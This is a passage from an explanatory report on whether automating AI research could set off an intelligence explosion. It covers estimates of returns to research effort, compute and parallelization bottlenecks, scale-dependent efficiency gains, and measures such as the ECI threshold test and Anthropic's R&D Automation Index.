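In another respect, the 17 months may be too long. The calculation starts from today's pace and assumes that full automation brings no immediate jump, although the workforce would suddenly grow from thousands to perhaps millions. Leaving the jump out is reasonable because the equation gives implausible results for it. With a λ of 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast overnight. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not finish all software research in five minutes, since they would have to wait for experiments and make some discoveries in sequence. Jones designed his equation for economies that grow by a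 few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a jump like this.

### How researchers estimate r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models from how fast research effort had grown and software had improved in each field. They measured effort by counting published papers in OpenAlex, a public database. For software, they used existing estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given result fell each year. They then used Bayesian statistics, with deliberately weak starting assumptions, to find which values of r fitted both measures.

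Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. At any of these values, progress would accelerate if AI could do all the research and nothing else held it back. But the 90% intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The last two intervals include values at which progress would fade.

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. They leave out people who train models without publishing, and a count of language papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, relies on "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. For the other side of the ratio, software progress, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Reasoning models may have sped it up.

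Chan and colleagues add that compute grew quickly throughout the period. Some methods, including the Transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so an estimate that credits such gains to researchers is likely to be too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better use of tools, which biases them downward.

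Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency had tripled. They guessed that compute accounted for about two-thirds of the research budget, and weighted the two inputs accordingly. On a logarithmic scale, this gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

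which is just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar calculation, assuming that efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, and got exactly 1.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate differ. If research effort triples each year, annual efficiency gains of 2.5-fold imply an r of 0.83, 3.5-fold gains imply 1.14, and tenfold gains imply 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues cite research supporting each of these rates, although the 2.5-fold figure covers only the main stage of training, while the other two cover every stage. Effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

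These estimates don't settle whether r is above 1. The paper counts suggest that it is, and the company data put it close to 1, but the company data count compute as part of the effort, whereas in a purely software-driven explosion only labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute matters to research as much as its share of the budget suggests, the relevant value is about a third of each estimate, which is below 1 in every case. They conclude that more analysis of the existing data will not help much and that companies should run experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and seeing what they achieve.

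### How quick and how large an explosion might be

Besides r, a forecast has to include the jump in speed when AI takes over the research and the point at which software cannot get much better. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated all three for a company with fixed compute.

Davidson and Houlden began with an AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour would then rise 900-fold, but software progress would speed up by much less. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast and thinking 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. A survey of five AI researchers suggested about ten times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median estimate of eight times, with a range from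 two to 32, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easiest discoveries.

For r, they started from an earlier estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | Median r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
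| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Discoveries get harder by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and it depends mostly on judgement. Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment doubled r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final figure would be well below 1. One of the later adjustments has firmer support. OpenAI found that efficiency in image recognition, measured at a fixed level of ability, doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch AI's estimate.

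Finally, Davidson and Houlden estimated how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They assumed that training the first such AI would take 10²⁸ calculations, while a person's brain does about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Software could improve beyond that point, because people live for only a few decades and spend little of that time studying any one subject. They estimated the total possible improvement at 6 to 16 powers of ten, and called this a massive uncertainty. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there.

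They ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges and got the following probabilities:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to compute and half to software. Three years of overall progress from software alone would therefore take six years' worth of software progress. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about another three to get from there to OpenAI's o3. An advance of that size within a year would fit Chan and colleagues' description of an explosion. Davidson and Houlden think a thirtyfold speed-up over a whole year would require a major new approach to AI. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation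 and put little faith in the exact numbers.

The initial jump in speed matters more in this model than the feedback does. With roughly the median value of every parameter, the simulation gives about three years of progress in the first year. The pace peaks after two or three months, only about 15% above where it began, then falls as software nears its limits. If progress had stayed eight times as fast for the whole year, the company would have gained four years. The more dramatic outcomes need a larger jump, a much higher r or a more distant ceiling.

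Unlike Davidson and Houlden's calculation, Chan and colleagues' has no initial jump, so all of the speed-up comes from acceleration. Both calculations give years of progress within months, but different evidence would count against each. If r were 0.95, the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' calculation would disappear, while Davidson and Houlden's first year would look much the same, as long as AI made research eight times as fast when it took over.

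### Loops through chips and money

So far the company's compute has been fixed. In 2025, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished the software loop from two hardware loops. In the *chip-technology* loop, AI designs better chips, and each new chip can run more AI. In the *chip-production* loop, AI and robots help make more chips. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on all three loops, because it is proportional to the number of chips multiplied by the power of each chip and by algorithmic efficiency. Doubling all three quantities makes the workforce eight times as large.

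Solomonoff's 1985 model was a chip-technology loop, in which artificial computer scientists made computing cheaper, so the same money could buy more of them. AI already helps to design chips, but the hardware loops are much slower than the software loop because new chip factories take years to build. The chip-production loop is likely to be the slowest, because it requires machines that can do physical work.

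Cunningham and colleagues describe a further loop through the economy, in which more capable AI produces more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. They write that this is self-evidently already happening inside individual companies, although investors still provide much of the money. In their model, loops too weak to sustain an acceleration separately can do so together if their strengths add up to more than 1, as with a software loop of 0.7 and economic loops of 0.2 and 0.3.

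Growing compute also makes the threshold at r = 1 less important. Suppose AI does all of the research, r is below 1, and compute grows at a steady exponential rate. In the standard model, progress then settles into a steady exponential, with efficiency doubling r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of compute. That is one doubling if r is 0.5 and four if r is 0.8. With r at 0.8, a company that doubled its chips every year would double its software's efficiency four times a year, about one and a half times the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. This acceleration would not be self-sustaining, because it would fade if the supply of chips stopped growing.

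## What could hold the feedback back

In the standard model, automated research accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The model assumes that AI can do all of the work and that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion at any workforce size. It also leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments. Shortages of power, capital and human-written data could slow any AI company, but the feedback could also stall in a company that had enough of all three.

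### Compute for experiments

If a company automated its research without buying more chips, it might have millions of AI researchers sharing the compute that thousands of people had used for experiments. How much this matters depends on how much thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers can discard weak ideas early and learn more from each experiment, but they eventually have to train a network to test an idea.

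Economists describe this trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises its compute per researcher. The inputs are *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road. A common formula for total research effort is

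F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how much F rises when γ is one-half, both inputs start at 1, and only the number of researchers grows.

| σ | 1,000 times the researchers | 1,000,000 times | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | At most 512 |
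| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | About 320,000 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for a company with fixed chips. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies that r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by the researchers' share of the effort, which is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates fell to about a third of their original size. If σ is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating unless discoveries get easier to find. If they did, a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

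The estimates of σ use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute, on the assumption that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's leading model. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the leading model needs a hundred times as much, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If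 σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-size experiments is therefore constant in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs only 10%.

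The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though too close to distinguish from it. A value of 0.9 would in theory rule out endless acceleration, but as the table shows, research effort could still rise several hundredfold before reaching the limit.

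The main question is therefore whether experiments have to grow with the leading models. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they have derived scaling laws from very small ones, and AI might learn to extrapolate better. If AI researchers could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips.

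Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, staff and compute would be complements.

### Gains that depend on scale

Even good ideas may be worth less to a company that has stopped adding compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which inventions made training more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one feature at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed. Most of the features each cut the compute needed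 by less than half. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain.

The missing gains seem to depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target for the loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. By extrapolating, they estimated that it would be about 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017's training runs. For the runs of 2023, which used far more compute, they estimated that even an early version of the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

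This happens when the loss falls along a steeper curve with the new method than with the old one. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new, the new method's advantage grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute that the old method uses. If a is three-quarters of b, the advantage is proportional to the fourth root of C, so it grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the finding in the same way, as a change in the exponent of the scaling law.

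Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data. Both changes become more valuable as compute grows.

These results support Chan and colleagues' warning that estimates of r may be too high for a company with fixed chips. Much of the measured rise in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 came from using the Transformer in increasingly large training runs, which required no further discovery.

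Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models and 1.5-fold at small scale. The first rate gave an r of 0.83 in the earlier calculation, and the second gives only 0.37. For a company that has a great deal of compute but adds no more, r probably lies between these values, because the company would get the full benefit of new ideas at its present scale, but old ones would not become more valuable.

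The measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. A chart could therefore show exponential progress for years after researchers had stopped finding better methods.

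Scale could make discoveries harder to make as well as less valuable, because a method that helps a lot in large runs may look mediocre in a small test. That would strengthen the case that experiments must grow with the leading models. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper curve using networks of at most 29 million parameters, which suggests that researchers can find some of these methods with little compute if they test at several sizes instead of one.

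The 2023 figures are also uncertain because they are extrapolated from the same small networks, and a slight error in the exponent becomes a large error over such a long extrapolation. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Another study it cites estimates that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. A leading company that stopped buying chips today would still have an enormous number of them, so if its AI researchers invented something as good as the Transformer, the company would get most of the benefit immediately.

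### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go only ten times as fast, however good the AI became. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to scientific progress:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can do and S is how many times faster it does that share.

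| Share AI can do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

The tenfold cap applies only if people do the remaining tenth at the same speed as before and nothing else can replace it. For example, if people are still better than AI at choosing which of ten experiments to run, a company with spare compute could run all ten instead. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest.

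The share itself may also change. Each time the part that only people can do shrinks by a factor of ten, the cap rises tenfold. Tadepalli builds this into a model of automated research in which a 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share by μ per cent. In the extreme case where no task can replace another, the pace that people allow is proportional to A^μ, where A is algorithmic efficiency. Putting this into the standard model gives

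dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λμ − β)

so progress accelerates when λμ is greater than β, or equivalently when μ is greater than 1/r. If r is 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, μ must be above 0.72. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to remove at least 39% of the tasks that people still do. If automation stopped for good at 90%, μ would be zero, and progress would speed up once and then gradually slow as discoveries got harder.

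Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion for an economy with several fields of research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Growth also has to overcome diminishing returns, and two kinds of feedback help it do so. Progress in one field can help others, and higher economic output can pay for more research.

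Improvements in one field can speed up research in another. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and hardware research by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up software research by 0.3% and hardware research by 0.5%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 and 0.5 are both below 1. But if software improves by 1% and hardware by 0.76%, software research speeds up by 1.03% and hardware research by 0.78%. Research in each field has then sped up by a slightly larger percentage than the technology has improved, so progress in both can keep accelerating.

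In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. The simulation includes feedback through hardware and the wider economy, so it does not show that software alone could overcome the bottlenecks. The result also depends on software research being fully automated, which a sceptic about hard tasks would deny. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow down the rest.

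### Time that more researchers cannot save

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues think the most important is probably the training run, which can last three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, a company could complete only about four rounds of improvement a year. Ord calls this limit generation time.

A company can get around the time it takes to train a new model in two ways. It can keep improving a model it has already trained, by giving it better tools or more reinforcement learning. It can also use gains in efficiency to shorten the next run instead of training a stronger model. If efficiency doubles between runs and the company splits the gain evenly between shortening the run and strengthening the model, each run is about 29% shorter than the last. Starting from a three-month run, ten runs take about ten months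 instead of thirty, and the tenth lasts four days. But the tenth model is trained with only 23 times as much effective compute as the first, compared with 512 times if every run had lasted three months. Shorter runs therefore speed up the feedback but weaken each round of it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Having more researchers might not help much with the other steps either. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects, as Ho and Whitfill do, that the standard equation lets progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. With a λ of 0.6, the equation implies that 14 million times as many researchers would cut a doubling from 4.5 months to ten minutes. Trammell, who leads economic research at Epoch AI, argues by analogy that no number of today's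 engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them, and use the results to decide what to change next.

He gives two reasons why AI research has the same problem. Experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and learn from one another's results, which limits how many can usefully work at any given time. Better technology can raise that limit, for example a simulator that let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

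Whether research explodes then depends on how fast this limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the standard model's conclusion holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but does not make progress accelerate indefinitely.

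Trammell still thinks that automated research would probably lead to an explosion. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and results immediately. He expects a large jump in the number of researchers that can work together when AI takes over the research. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Further training could make the copies more varied.

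His argument weakens forecasts more than it weakens the hypothesis, because researchers have barely studied how fast the limit could rise. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed time. The results would show when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work and how much improved coordination helps.

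### Quick answers and slow ones

The speed of feedback also matters. An AI agent can quickly measure the effect of a change to training code, but in biology it may have to wait for a laboratory experiment. A skill that needs 1,000 rounds of trial and correction takes six weeks to learn at an hour a round, but 58 years at three weeks a round. Running many trials at once helps only when they don't depend on one another's results. People can sometimes demonstrate the right answer instead, but they may struggle to do so for a system that is better than they are.

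An explosion might therefore be limited to the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms. The broad capabilities that raise economic output will accelerate as well only if gains in efficiency keep improving them. In the earlier example, the feedback had a total strength of 1.3, enough for efficiency to accelerate. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency at first raises broad capabilities by 1%, but this effect becomes 0.5% weaker with each further 1% gain. Cunningham and colleagues' condition subtracts the 0.5 from the 1.3, which gives 0.8. Because this is below 1, the growth of broad capabilities slows down even while efficiency is accelerating.

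A shortage of suitable training data could hold back the economic feedback that pays for chips. AI might surpass people at optimising code before it had enough good examples of other work to learn from. A company would then have ever cheaper and more numerous AI researchers, but they would contribute much less to that feedback. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that progress on easily checked tasks could eventually spread to other tasks, but they don't estimate how long that would take.

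The same problem arises within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of network. Some of the easily checked work has little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a network already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double the network's speed. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to a single new design, the Transformer. If future progress also depends on rare inventions of that kind, AI could automate most of a laboratory's daily work and still only modestly speed up the improvement of its models.

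## How an explosion would be recognised, and what measurements show now

An intelligence explosion would be under way if AI were making AI progress accelerate. Acceleration is hard to measure because the shape of the progress curve depends on the scale used to measure progress. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the routine research work at the leading companies and models were improving quickly, but neither fact shows that an explosion has begun.

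### Scales that change the curve

Ord illustrates the problem with chess. The usual rating system, Elo, rests on a model that gives each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, and the Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of strength. Suppose that a chess program gains 200 rating points a year and always plays the same opponent, who was its equal at the start. Ignoring draws, its results would be:

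| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

For the same program, the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the chance of winning levels off. Ord doubts that people agree on which scale is the natural one for AI, and thinks there may be no right answer.

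If a program's strength became infinite on a certain date, the logarithm of its strength would too. A claim that growth is singular therefore holds on both scales or on neither. But a claim that growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not.

Percentages are different again, since they stop at 100. This matters for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. With b equal to 1 in METR's formula, a model with a horizon of 8 hours has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A horizon of 80 hours raises the chance of completing that task to 91%, and one of 800 hours raises it to 99%. If the horizon became infinite, the model would succeed every time at tasks like METR's. Ord points out that it might still be unable to keep learning, learn from few examples or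 be creative, because the tasks do not test these abilities.

Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. They call this a *coordinate singularity*. An infinite time horizon would likewise result from the choice of measure, though an AI that achieved it might still be dangerous.

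### What a stretch of data can show

Even with an agreed scale, researchers could not establish from measurements whether growth will become infinite. That depends on how the rate of progress responds to ability at every level, however high, and they can measure only the levels that AI has already passed through. Suppose that two quantities start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, one with a growth exponent of 1 and the other with an exponent of 1.1. After one unit of time they have reached 2.72 and 2.87, a difference of about 5%, but only the second ever becomes infinite, after ten units. A measurement as imprecise as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, could not detect a 5% difference.

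Slow growth is also inconclusive, because faster growth later can make up for it. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising and how far AI companies can shorten each round of improvement. He suggests that governments might require the companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning.

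Researchers can detect an acceleration more easily than they can predict that growth will become infinite, but an acceleration can have many causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came at about the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was doing hardly any of the research then. At Anthropic, it wrote only a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025, according to Chan and colleagues. The acceleration is therefore more likely to have come from a new training method that people invented than from AI doing the research.

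Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures and finds the acceleration in only three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. On the fourth, built from a test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fits best. Models taking that test have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The WeirdML data cover only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the test could have missed a modest change.

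Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much can depend on one model. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its internal version of the ECI, an earlier one and a later one, and tried different dates for the break between them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the results, gives the figures:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
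|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The larger figure is based on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The essay suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a bigger model, in which case the jump could be temporary. Todd made the same point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell. Later data supported the smaller figure, which is close to the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic that autumn.

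### The 15% test

Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test based on how much one more point on the ECI increases the productivity of AI research. If the increase is above about 15%, the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The test does not depend on the shape of a curve.

The calculation follows the loop round once. Across the models that Epoch AI has measured, multiplying training compute by 2.7 goes with a gain of about 6.5 ECI points, and a doubling goes with about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency should also add 4.5 points. They take the returns to research effort, r, to be 1, which means that each further doubling of efficiency needs a doubling of research effort. The 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort if progress is to keep its pace without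 more people or chips. In general, the condition is

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

If r is 1, the gain per point has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

To see how close the real figure might be, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff who answered a survey about Mythos Preview said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to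 rise almost twelvefold.

The comparison suggests that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration, but both numbers are uncertain. The threshold depends on r, which depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The table shows results for the range of published estimates of that rate, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
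|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7% and the 9% is above it.

The 9% figure is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that staff overestimated their gains. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point. The staff survey also asked about people's own work, while the test concerns all research effort, including experiments. If human labour counts for a third of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by about 60%, or 3% a point. The calculation also pairs a survey about one model with the score of another.

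However, the figure for the latest points could be much higher than the average over all 16. If the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the next eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 14% a point, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

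Their paper also contains the information needed for a second estimate, which does not rely on surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that a one-point gain in ECI is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. A company benefits only in proportion to the share of its research budget spent on running those copies. Even if one point is equivalent to 30% more copies, that share would have to be just over half for the company's gain to reach 15%. The companies do not publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. It may not stay low for long, given how fast OpenAI's use of AI for internal coding has grown.

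Chan and colleagues cite this paper in judging that AI is still below the threshold for an explosion, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that people need evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a new measure of this kind, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

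Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Chan and colleagues date the figure of less than 1% to March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

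Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, such as Slack messages. Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that the company concedes there is no standard method for such a measure and that using AI to judge work done by AI carries a risk. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the figure.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the report the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If a team that used to do 100 units of work has agents do 35 more, AI's share rises from nothing to 26% while people do as much as before. Progress might then be a third faster, or hardly any faster if the extra units were experiments that nobody had thought worth running. Even if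 AI instantly did 26% of the existing work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

The number of agents is just as hard to interpret. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so 30,000 agents that were each as good as a person would have multiplied Anthropic's research staff several times over. An agent that needs supervision adds much less, and supervising it takes up staff time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck.

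OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration*, a post of September 2026, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities, and OpenAI reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The word "intern" is fair for such a system, but the claim again rests on the company's own measurements.

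### Tests of AI as a researcher

AI systems' results on tests with known answers or clear scores are mixed. In one such test, CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

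Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that is more directly relevant to an explosion because it measured the effect of spending more on AI agents that do research. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many volunteers had already worked hard to improve. Interviews with some of the volunteers suggested that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Further spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer.

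Cunningham and a colleague had compared such agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches and cannot reach the rest. If this is typical, running a million more copies of today's models would add little, even if the standard model implies otherwise. The evidence is thin, since the agents' curve comes from a single run on one heavily optimised task. A better model might also find improvements that today's models cannot. The result is therefore more informative about the value of extra copies than of extra ability.

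### Whether the research has sped up

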